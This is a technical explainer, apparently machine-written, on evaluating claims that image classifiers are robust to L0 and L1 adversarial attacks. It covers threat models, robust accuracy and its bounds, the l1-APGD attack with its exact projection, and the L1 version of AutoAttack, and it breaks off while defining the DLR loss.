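# Evaluating Claimed Robustness to L0 and L1 Attacks

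## What an L0 or L1 robustness claim states

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks. An attacker can make a network trained in the ordinary way choose a wrong class by altering the image, often too slightly to change what a person would see in it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that its correct predictions stay correct under such changes. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for a harmful change to each image in a test set, and count the images for which it finds none.

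Every classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole image, so a robustness claim needs a limit on the change. An L0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker may alter, but each can change by any amount. An L1 budget limits the total size of the changes, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compared the few-pixel attack to failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. An L0 budget also suits inputs made of yes-or-no features, such as those of some malware detectors, because these features cannot change by a small amount.

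The limit on how much an attacker may change an input is part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They call for a threat model even where nobody expects a real attacker, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the robustness claim or any large change to the input would. In L0 and L1 tests, the attacker usually aims for any wrong class (an untargeted attack). A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

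### How the budgets count

A colour image stores three colour values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). Many of the published tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. A photograph from the larger ImageNet collection, at the usual 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values.

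Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, and xᵢⱼ for colour value j of pixel i. The budgets are then:

- L1: Σᵢ Σⱼ |x′ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| ≤ ε.
- L0 in colour values: at most k pairs (i, j) have x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ.
- L0 in pixels: at most k pixels i have x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ for one or more of their three values.

Researchers call both measures norms, although L0 is not strictly one, because doubling a change does not double its L0 count. Two other norms come up often because many robust networks were built for them. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.

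The altered input must also be a valid image, so every colour value has to stay between 0 and 1. The set of inputs that satisfy this is the image box. Under an L0 budget, the box is the only limit on how far a chosen pixel may move. Its role is easier to overlook under an L1 budget. The common L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, which without the box an attacker could spend on a single colour value. Inside the box, a value can move by at most 1, or by at most 0.5 if it starts at mid-grey (0.5). Spending the whole budget therefore takes at least 12 colour values, and at least 24 if they all start at mid-grey. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) treat the intersection of the L1 ball with the box as the real threat model. They add that the box matters more for L1 than for the other norms, whose usual CIFAR-10 budgets are numerically much smaller (0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞).

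### Pixels or colour values

Papers use k for both L0 counts, pixels and colour values, but the two permit quite different changes. An attacker allowed 24 pixels may change 72 colour values. An attacker allowed 24 colour values may change eight whole pixels, or one channel in each of 24 pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, call these threat models "not directly comparable", and their results illustrate the difference.

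They attacked two CIFAR-10 networks at k = 24 in both units. Both networks came from adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the network during training and trains it on them. The training attacks had an L1 budget for one network and an L2 budget for the other. Converted from the paper's error rates, the share of test images that each network still classified correctly under the strongest attack was:

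| Network | k = 24 pixels | k = 24 colour values |
|---|---|---|
| L1-trained | 19.0% | 61.7% |
| L2-trained | 14.3% | 36.6% |

A reader who mistook the 61.7% for a result in pixels would think the L1-trained network is more than three times as robust as it is. The gap between the networks also grows from under 5 points in pixels to 25 points in colour values. Croce and colleagues expected something like this, because a change to 24 colour values has an L1 size of at most 24, fairly close to the budget used in L1 training, whereas a change to 24 pixels can reach 72.

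No formula converts one figure into the other, but each can be used to bound the other. A change to k colour values touches at most k pixels, and a change to k pixels alters at most 3k colour values. A network's true robustness at 24 pixels is therefore at least its robustness at 72 colour values and at most its robustness at 24 colour values. In the table above, the upper bound is far from the pixel result.

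### Why an L0 claim does not cover L1, or the reverse

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are k = 20 pixels for L0 attacks and ε = 12 for L1 attacks. Twenty pixels hold 60 colour values, so an attacker who moves each value from one end of its 0-to-1 scale to the other makes a change of L1 size 60, five times the L1 budget. Even if all 60 values start at mid-grey, pushing them to black or white makes a change of L1 size 30.

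Conversely, an attacker can spread an L1 budget of 12 evenly over all 3,072 colour values. Each value then changes by about 0.0039, just under one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The result is nearly invisible but alters all 1,024 pixels, fifty times as many as the L0 budget allows.

The sets overlap in a small region. Any change to four pixels has an L1 size of at most 12, so a network that resisted every L1 change of size 12 would also resist every four-pixel change, though it might still fail against a five-pixel change. Robustness to 20-pixel changes does not guarantee robustness at any L1 budget, because even a tiny budget lets the attacker change every pixel.

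L1 attacks can succeed with either concentrated or diffuse changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any one colour value could move. On an ordinary ImageNet network with ε = 20, a standard L1 attack succeeded on 89.0% of the correctly classified images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. They measured the spread of each change by its effective support, the squared L1 size divided by the squared L2 size, which equals n when n values move by the same amount. At matched L1 size, the cap raised the median from about 215 colour values to about 1,770. Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against L∞ changes, every cap they tried reduced the same attack's successes by more than 5%, perhaps because such training already covers small changes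 spread over the whole image. An L1 claim has to hold for both concentrated and diffuse changes, so a test that looks only for sparse ones misses some of the changes the budget allows.

### What the attacker knows and searches for

A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each colour value would affect the scores. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Most black-box attacks in L0 and L1 testing use the scores, but a stricter variant, the hard-label attack, uses only the predicted class.

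The attacker's assumed knowledge under a robustness claim is separate from the attacks used to test it. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, except perhaps for something small and replaceable, like a key. An attacker with full knowledge can still ignore the gradients, so a white-box evaluation should include black-box attacks, which are often stronger than gradient-based ones for L0 budgets. Robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse.

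Attacks also differ in the question they try to answer. A fixed-budget attack takes k or ε as given and looks for a misclassification inside it. It usually does so by pushing down the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class,

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′),

where f_j is the score of class j and y the correct class. The attack has succeeded once m is negative. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. One run of it yields a whole curve, since for any budget the tester can count the images whose smallest known adversarial change exceeds it.

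A minimum-norm attack, though convenient, can be weaker than a fixed-budget attack at the budget in the claim. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested both kinds on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks at 20 pixels. The minimum-norm attack σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images unbroken, while the fixed-budget attack Sparse-RS left 6% to 18%. On ImageNet at 50 pixels, however, σ-zero was stronger on four of five networks, so a tester cannot settle on one attack in advance for all models.

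### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before any attack and under every attack the tester ran. It therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, the share classified correctly before any attack. A stronger attack produces a lower robust accuracy.

When several attacks run on the same images, an image counts as broken if any one of them succeeds on it. Suppose a tester runs two attacks, A and B, on ten images and gets the following invented results.

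| Images | Before attack | After A | After B | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | correct | broken | correct | broken |
| 3, 4 | correct | broken | broken | broken |
| 5, 6, 7 | correct | correct | broken | broken |
| 8, 9 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Attack B is the better single attack, and alone it gives a robust accuracy of 40%. The ensemble breaks every image that either attack breaks, images 1 to 7, which lowers robust accuracy to 20%. To compute this, the tester scores each attack on each image as 1 if the prediction stays correct and 0 if not, takes the minimum score for each image, and then averages over the images. Averaging first and then picking the best attack gives 40%, which overstates robustness, and Carlini and colleagues warn against it in their checklist.

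This effect occurs in practice, though it is usually smaller than in the invented case. For one CIFAR-10 network, with attacks allowed to change up to 20 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracy of 8.9% under sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks, and 8.5% under the paper's own single attack. Out of 1,000 images, the single attack broke 15 that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 11 that the single attack missed. Counting only the images that survived both gives a robust accuracy of 7.4%.

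Some papers report the same outcome as an attack success rate or a robust error. Attack success rate usually excludes images the model misclassified before the attack, so in the table above it is seven out of nine, or 78%. Robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, is 80% here. Converting a success rate into robust accuracy requires the clean accuracy, which is one reason a report needs to include it.

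### Bounds from above and from below

The measured figure estimates the true one, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget permits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that computing this share exactly is in general intractable. For L0, the obstacle is the number of possible sets of pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, count about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28 by 28 image. For 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways, not counting the choice of colours.

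An attack tests only selected points in this space. A success is conclusive because anyone can count the changed pixels, check the image box, and confirm that the model misclassifies the altered image. A failure shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found no adversarial example. The step size may have been wrong, the search too short, or the gradients misleading (gradient masking). The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

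Experiments by Shirian and colleagues incidentally show how loose the bound can be. On a second ImageNet network, with the same L1 budget of 20, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of the correctly classified images. When they also limited the change in each colour value to 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. Every adversarial example that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the looser one, so at least 78.75% of those images were breakable under the looser rule. The first run therefore underestimated the breakable share by at least 15 percentage points, and its output alone would not have revealed this.

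A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. A certificate proves that no change to a given image within the budget alters the prediction, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. If a verifier certified image 8 in the invented example but could not certify image 9, the true figure would be either 10% or 20%, depending on whether image 9 is robust. A failed proof, like a failed attack, does not settle whether an image is robust. Croce and colleagues observe that certified figures often fall far below the real robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Proofs are also hard to obtain for L0 budgets, and the main results of Deng and colleagues concern five-pixel budgets on small networks.

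Most published robust accuracy figures for L0 and L1 attacks are therefore only upper bounds. When a paper ranks one defense above another, it compares two upper bounds, and part of the gap may come from an attack that happened to suit one model better.

### The elements of a testable claim

A claim such as "the model is robust to sparse attacks" is too vague for a tester to refute. The left column below lists what the claim and its evidence have to include, and the right column gives those details for one of the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

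| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | L0 |
| Unit | whole pixels |
| Budget | k = 20 |
| Input scaling | colour values from 0 to 1; a changed pixel may take any value in the image box |
| Data | CIFAR-10 test images 2000–3999 |
| Attacker's knowledge | full access to the network, gradients included |
| Attacks and iterations | two versions of the white-box attack sparse-PGD and the black-box attack Sparse-RS, 10,000 iterations or queries each |
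| Result | robust accuracy 6.3% |

Small differences in the budget greatly affect accuracy under attack. The same paper's undefended CIFAR-10 network still classifies 5.7% of the images correctly when the attack can change five pixels, but only 0.1% when it can change ten. A claim also has to state the image size along with the budget, since 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.04% of an ImageNet one.

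Scaling is a common source of error in L1 claims. An ε of 12 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 3,060 on the scale from 0 to 255. Many networks also normalise the image first, subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a typical spread. If the divisor is 0.25, a change of size 12 measured after normalisation is a change of 3 in the raw image, so a tester who measures there gives the attacker a quarter of the stated budget. Shirian and colleagues avoid this by measuring in the raw image and treating the normalisation as part of the classifier. Rescaling doesn't change an L0 count, but an L0 attack with the wrong limits on pixel values will still fill its pixels with the wrong colours.

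A robustness claim should not limit how many iterations an attacker may run; the iteration count belongs with the evidence for the claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to threat models that cap the attacker's computing power, for instance by allowing fewer than several thousand iterations. They regard two models as equally robust even if one takes a second to break and the other takes ten. A critic who runs the attack for longer, or runs a different attack, is still testing the original claim, but not if they exceed the perturbation budget or switch to another norm. Carlini and colleagues consider results outside the claimed budget or norm useful because they show where a defense stops helping, but do not count them as a break.

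## Gradient attacks within an L1 budget

Most white-box attacks with a fixed budget are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the original image, or at a random image within the budget, and repeats two operations. It computes the gradient of a loss and takes a step that should raise the loss. If the step leads outside the allowed set, PGD then projects, which means that it replaces the result with the nearest allowed image in Euclidean distance. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Raising it makes the correct answer less likely. (The word "descent" comes from problems where the aim is to minimise something. An attack climbs.)

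PGD has a standard form for L2 and L∞ budgets, but it had none for L1 when Croce and Hein studied it in 2021. They judged the two L1 versions then in use weaker than the best L1 attacks of other kinds. They traced the weakness to how both versions handled the image box and how many colour values they changed in each step, and built a stronger version called l1-APGD. Anyone who writes an L1 attack from scratch can make the same mistakes. The code will still run and produce valid adversarial examples, but too few, so the network will look more robust than it is.

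### Choosing a step

An image has d colour values (3,072 on CIFAR-10), and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to value i. A small change v raises the loss by about Σ gᵢvᵢ. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) defines the steepest step as the v that maximises this sum among all changes of size at most α, the step size. Attacks normally measure v in the same norm as the budget. Under L∞, the steepest step moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Under L2, it follows the gradient. Under L1, each unit of change to value i raises the sum by at most |gᵢ|, so the steepest step puts all of α into the one colour value with the largest |gᵢ|.

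A hundred such steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 colour values. The attack can also get stuck. If the chosen value is already 0 or 1 and the gradient would push it outside that range, the step changes nothing, so the gradient stays the same and the next iteration picks the same value.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) addressed both problems with an attack called SLIDE (sparse L1 descent). At each iteration, SLIDE ignores any colour value already at the edge of the box if its gradient points outward. It keeps the values whose gradients are at or above a chosen percentile in absolute size and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign. It then projects the total change onto the L1 ball. The default is the 99th percentile, so SLIDE changes 1% of the colour values per step, or about 31 on CIFAR-10.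 With the step size of 3.06 that Croce and Hein used at ε = 12, each of the 31 values moves by about 0.1.

Tramèr and Boneh ran the attacks on undefended networks for up to 1,000 steps, and SLIDE with a suitable percentile raised the loss far more than plain PGD with its one-value step. It also beat a Frank-Wolfe attack, which avoids projection by moving towards the best point in the allowed set according to the current gradient. They suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack did worse because its step size shrinks, which gives too much weight to the first few steps. SLIDE was also about as effective as EAD, a slower attack described below. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of about 7.8, the robust accuracies under the two attacks differed by less than two points. These results made SLIDE look like an adequate test at the time.

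Maini and colleagues used a variant that draws a number k at random between 5 and 20 at each step, then moves the k colour values with the largest gradients by α/k each, with α = 1 on CIFAR-10. It selects only values that can move without leaving the box. They report that the random k reduced the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had observed. They also restarted their attacks up to ten times from different random points, which lowered measured accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their models.

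### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

After each step, both attacks projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped to the image box. The projection acts on v, the total change from the original image. It subtracts one number λ from the size of every vᵢ and sets changes smaller than λ to zero. The attack picks λ so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε. Clipping then sets any colour value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0.

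The resulting image obeys both limits, but it is often not the nearest image that does. Suppose an image has three colour values, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), with a budget of ε = 0.5 and a proposed change of (1.0, 0.4, 0). The ball projection reduces the total change from 1.4 to 0.5 using λ = 0.5, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0). The first colour value would then be 1.4, so clipping cuts its change to 0.1. The final change, (0.1, 0, 0), uses a fifth of the budget, because the projection removed the change to the second value and left the whole budget to the first, where the box did not allow most of it.

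The exact projection takes the box into account while it divides up the budget. Let rᵢ be the room that colour value i has in the proposed direction, 1 − xᵢ if the change is upward and xᵢ if it is downward. The nearest allowed image never moves a value against the proposed direction, so only the sizes wᵢ of the new changes are unknown. They have to minimise

½ Σ (|vᵢ| − wᵢ)², subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ rᵢ and Σ wᵢ ≤ ε.

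The budget is the only constraint that links the colour values to one another. Putting a price λ on each unit of budget separates them, and each wᵢ then minimises ½(|vᵢ| − wᵢ)² + λwᵢ on its own. Without the limits on wᵢ, the answer would be |vᵢ| − λ. With them, it is

wᵢ = max{0, min{|vᵢ| − λ, rᵢ}}.

If the changes fit the budget with λ = 0, the projection is finished. Otherwise λ is the number that makes Σ wᵢ equal to ε.

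In the example, the first value has room for 0.1 and the second for 0.5. With λ = 0, the changes are 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to the whole budget of 0.5, so the exact projection is (0.1, 0.4, 0).

As λ grows, the total Σ wᵢ decreases piecewise linearly, and its slope changes only where λ equals some |vᵢ| or some |vᵢ| − rᵢ. To find λ, the attack sorts these 2d points, goes through them in increasing order until the total drops to ε, and solves a linear equation on the last segment. The running time grows as d log d, as it does for the standard method for the L1 ball alone.

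Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball gives the right answer in the example above, but not in general. If the proposed change is (1.0, 0.6, 0), clipping leaves (0.1, 0.5, 0), and the ball projection then subtracts 0.05 from each nonzero value to give (0.05, 0.45, 0). The exact answer is again (0.1, 0.4, 0). The reversed order uses the full budget but pulls the first value back from the edge of the box, even though the proposed change was largest there.

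SLIDE's rule of ignoring gradients that point outside the valid range does not help either, because it applies only once a value has reached 0 or 1. A value at 0.95 still receives its full share of the step and overshoots 1.

Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection is always at least as far from the original image, in L1 distance, as the result of projecting and then clipping. It is strictly farther whenever the ball projection falls outside the box and the exact projection uses the full budget. They also simulated single steps of size ε on random images. When a step changed fewer than 50 colour values, projecting and clipping ended well inside the budget, while the exact projection stayed at its edge. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, which is within this range, so it has difficulty reaching large parts of the allowed set.

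But the projection accounts for only part of the weakness. When Croce and Hein used the exact projection in SLIDE and in Maini and colleagues' version, both attacks improved only slightly. l1-APGD improved much more with it, probably because its larger steps overshoot the box more often.

### The steepest step inside the box

The one-value step is the steepest only if the box does not limit it. For a step that may use the whole budget, the best change δ maximises Σ gᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε and with x + δ inside the box. Every δᵢ should have the same sign as gᵢ, and its size cannot exceed rᵢ, the distance from xᵢ to the edge of the box in that direction. Each unit of budget used on value i adds |gᵢ| to the sum until the value reaches the edge.

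To solve this, the attack sorts the colour values by |gᵢ|, largest first, and moves each in turn to the edge of the box until it has used up the budget. If k is the smallest number of values whose rooms add up to at least ε, the first k − 1 move all the way to the edge and the k-th gets the remaining budget. For the image (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) with gradient (3, 2, 1) and ε = 0.5, the step is (0.1, 0.4, 0), with an estimated gain of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Putting the whole budget into the first value and then clipping gives the step (0.1, 0, 0), with an estimated gain of 0.3.

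The number of values in the steepest step therefore depends on the image and the gradient. Croce and Hein calculate its average for images whose colour values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, assuming that no gradient component is zero and that ε is at most (d − 1)/2. The rooms are then also independent and uniform. The step changes more than m values exactly when the first m rooms add up to less than ε, so the expected number is

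E[k] = Σ P(r₁ + … + rₘ ≤ ε), summed over m from 0 to d − 1.

These probabilities have a known formula (the Irwin-Hall distribution):

P(r₁ + … + rₘ ≤ ε) = (1/m!) Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(m, j) (ε − j)ᵐ, summed over j from 0 to the smaller of m and ⌊ε⌋.

A lower bound is easier to derive. No room exceeds 1, so the probability is 1 when m ≤ ε. The sum of m rooms is distributed symmetrically around m/2, so the probability is at least one half when m ≤ 2ε. Adding these terms gives an expected number of at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 for ε = 12. The exact value is about 24.7, which is close to 2ε because the average room is one half.

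Photographs do not have uniformly distributed colours, so 2ε is only a guide. Still, the result partly justifies changing several values per step, as SLIDE and Maini and colleagues' version did for speed, because the steepest step does involve more than one value. The result does not support fixing that number. It also does not imply that an attack should change 2ε values at every step, because the calculation relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and changing about 25 of 3,072 values at a time makes slow progress over 100 iterations.

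Croce and Hein tested how SLIDE's results depend on the fixed number of colour values it changes per step. They ran it with five settings, from 0.1% to 10% of the values, on twelve CIFAR-10 networks. The default of 1% was the strongest setting on eight networks, 3% on three, and 0.1% on one. A poor setting can greatly overstate a network's robustness. One L∞-trained network had 19.7% robust accuracy with the 1% setting and 64.4% with the 10% setting. Without tuning, l1-APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of the five SLIDE settings on eleven of the twelve networks.

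Steps that account for the box also exist for norms between L1 and L2. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) compares attacks across this range on convolutional and transformer networks. For norms above L1, it uses an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack that moves each colour value further when its gradient is larger and stops at the edge of the box. That attack is not defined for L1, where the paper uses l1-APGD.

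### How l1-APGD works

l1-APGD is an L1 version of Auto-PGD, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein that sets its own step size. The L1 version sets both the step size and the number of colour values to change. All its constants are fixed in advance, so the tester has only to choose the number of iterations. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Select the k colour values with the largest gradients in absolute size.
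3. Divide the step size η equally among them, and move each value by η/k in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the image box.
5. If the loss is higher than at any earlier point, save the image as the best so far.

The attack begins with k equal to a fifth of all colour values (614 on CIFAR-10) and a step size equal to the whole budget. At ε = 12, the first step moves each selected value by about 0.02, or five brightness levels in an ordinary image file. These broad first steps make fast progress and explore much of the allowed set.

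The attack then changes fewer values at each step. It adjusts its settings after every 4% of the iterations, or every four iterations in a run of 100. It counts the colour values that differ between the original image and the best image so far, and sets k to two thirds of that count. If 450 values differ, each of the next steps will change 300. The projection helps to reduce the count, because subtracting λ from every change returns the smallest ones to zero. No rule forces k towards the theoretical figure of 2ε, but Croce and Hein found that the average k came close to it in the last iterations, with some variation between networks.

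The same check sets the step size. If k has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the attack is still finding sparser solutions, so it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image so far. Otherwise, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. With ε = 12, successive reductions give 8, 5.3, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 and finally the minimum of 1.2. A stable count suggests that the attack has found roughly the right number of values and needs smaller steps to refine them. While the count is still falling, large steps remain useful because each reduction in k opens up a part of the allowed set that steps spread over more values could not explore.

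Restarting from the best image happens within a single run and discards only the steps taken since that image. The random restarts that Maini and colleagues used instead begin new runs from new starting points. A tester can add random restarts to l1-APGD as well.

The full version of l1-APGD also shrinks the L1 ball during the attack. The images with the highest loss probably lie on edges or corners of the allowed set, where many colour values are unchanged or at the limit of the box, and an attack confined to the set may need many iterations to reach them. The same images lie in the interior of a larger L1 ball. l1-APGD therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations within a radius of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε, and the last 40% within ε, always inside the image box. After each of the first two phases, it projects its result onto the next, smaller set and continues from there. Images from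 those two phases may exceed the budget, so they do not count as adversarial examples for the claim.

Croce and Hein tested the components on two CIFAR-10 networks, one L1-trained and one L2-trained. SLIDE and the version by Maini and colleagues soon stopped improving, while l1-APGD with a single radius reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy. Using three phases improved the attack further. The single-radius version beat both older attacks at 100 iterations even when it ran for only 25. The attack's schedule depends on the total number of iterations, and a longer run spends its early iterations exploring, so stopping a 100-iteration run after 25 gives a worse result than setting the total to 25 from the start.

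### Comparison with other white-box attacks

The main short-run test in *Mind the Box* compares l1-APGD with SLIDE and four minimum-norm attacks. In *EAD* (2017), Chen, Sharma and colleagues derived the oldest of the four, the elastic-net attack EAD, from an L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. EAD minimises the sum of a penalty for failing to cause a misclassification, the squared L2 size of the change, and its L1 size times a constant β. After each gradient step, it resets every colour value that has moved by β or less to its original level, and moves the others back by β. The L1 projection shrinks changes in the same way, but by an amount calculated from the budget instead of a fixed one. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes EAD as a Carlini-Wagner attack with added sparsity. Carlini and Wagner had used a change of variables to keep images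 inside the box, but Chen and colleagues found that with that method, changing β hardly affected the adversarial examples. EAD repeats the search with different weights on the misclassification penalty, nine times by default, and returns the successful image with the smallest distortion.

ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack from 2020, treats misclassification as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for violating it during the run, so it avoids EAD's repeated searches. B&B, named after Brendel and Bethge, starts from an image the network assigns to another class, finds the boundary between the classes by binary search, and follows it towards the original image. FAB, also part of the L1 version of AutoAttack, approximates the boundary near the current image by a flat surface and steps to the nearest point on that surface within the box.

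Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12 against twelve networks. Each attack had 100 iterations, except EAD, which kept its nine searches of 100 iterations each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the networks. Maini and colleagues trained the network in the "three norms" column on L1, L2 and L∞ adversarial examples together. The times are for 1,000 images on a PreAct ResNet-18, the architecture of the L1-trained and three-norm networks. The other two are larger.

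| Attack | Time (s) | L1-trained | Three norms | L2-trained | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.1 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| FAB | 32 | 67.5 | 61.8 | 39.9 | 20.9 |
| ALMA | 25 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 19.4 |
| SLIDE | 25 | 66.6 | 53.8 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| EAD | 105 | 64.6 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 14.5 |
| B&B | 149 | 62.4 | 52.1 | 36.8 | 12.2 |
| l1-APGD | 27 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 8.0 |

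l1-APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on eleven of the twelve networks. Its lead over SLIDE on those eleven ranged from 1.4 to 11.7 points, at almost the same cost in time. Its lead over the next best attack depended on how the network had been trained. On the four networks whose training included L1 changes, the lead was between 0.5 and 1.4 points, which is 5 to 14 images out of 1,000. On the seven trained only against L2 or L∞ changes, it was between 3.8 and 5.3 points. The choice of attack therefore matters most when a tester wants to know how well robustness to another norm carries over to L1.

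B&B was the second-strongest attack on seven networks, SLIDE on two, and EAD and ALMA on one each. A tester who had chosen one of these attacks because it did well on one network would have overestimated the robustness of others.

Maini and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 54.0% at ε = 12 for the three-norm network, using their own PGD and two black-box attacks with ten random restarts. A single run of l1-APGD lowered it to 50.4%.

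The comparison somewhat favours fixed-budget attacks, since the table counts only whether the four minimum-norm attacks found a change within the budget. A run of 100 iterations is also short for some minimum-norm attacks. With 1,000 iterations, ALMA lowered the L2-trained network's robust accuracy from 46.4% to 34.7%. With ten restarts, B&B lowered the L1-trained network's robust accuracy from 62.4% to 59.9%, below what l1-APGD reached in its single run. Part of l1-APGD's advantage in the table is therefore speed, which still matters to a tester with limited computing time, especially on larger images. On ImageNet, 100 steps on 1,000 images took B&B 3,612 seconds and l1-APGD 254 seconds.

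l1-APGD was also the strongest attack in the other short tests, which covered the four most robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16, two networks for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and two ImageNet networks at ε = 60. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein had to retune SLIDE to change 0.1% of the colour values per step, but they left l1-APGD's settings unchanged. On the L∞-trained ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 6.3% under l1-APGD, 9.5% under B&B and 11.5% under SLIDE.

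The exception among the twelve CIFAR-10 networks was a k-winners-take-all model, a defense with badly misleading gradients. Its accuracy was 41.4% under l1-APGD and 33.3% under SLIDE, but the black-box L1 Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

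## The L1 version of AutoAttack

No single attack in the previous section's comparison was strongest on every network, so a tester who runs only one may pick the wrong one. AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the original version for L2 and L∞ budgets. Many published defenses had failed under later attacks, and even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues had overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein blamed attacks that needed fresh tuning for each defense, and evaluations that relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the gap was more than 10 points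 for 13 classifiers. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible.

In 2021, Croce and Hein added an L1 version in the same paper as l1-APGD. It has these members:

| Member | Type | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD on cross-entropy | white-box, fixed-budget | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| l1-APGD on the targeted logit-ratio loss | white-box, fixed-budget | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
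| Targeted FAB | white-box, minimum-norm | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| L1 Square Attack | black-box, fixed-budget | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another and gives each one only the images that all earlier attacks failed on. This saves time without affecting the final robust accuracy.

### The two losses

Write f_j for the score of class j, y for the correct class, and p_j for the probability that the network assigns to class j, which is e^(f_j) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

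CE = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σⱼ e^(f_j),

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇f_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇f_j.

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_j is close to 0. Every term of the gradient is then tiny, and the computer may round them all to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. A network can reach this state without being any more robust, because multiplying all its scores by a large constant changes the probabilities but none of the predictions. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defense. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and PGD achieved little. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack measured the network's robustness much more accurately.

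Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a raw score). With f₍₁₎, f₍₂₎ and so on for the scores sorted from highest to lowest, it is

DLR = −(f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎).

The numerator contains the margin. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all scores cancels out. The ensemble uses a targeted form, which tries to raise one chosen class t above the correct one:

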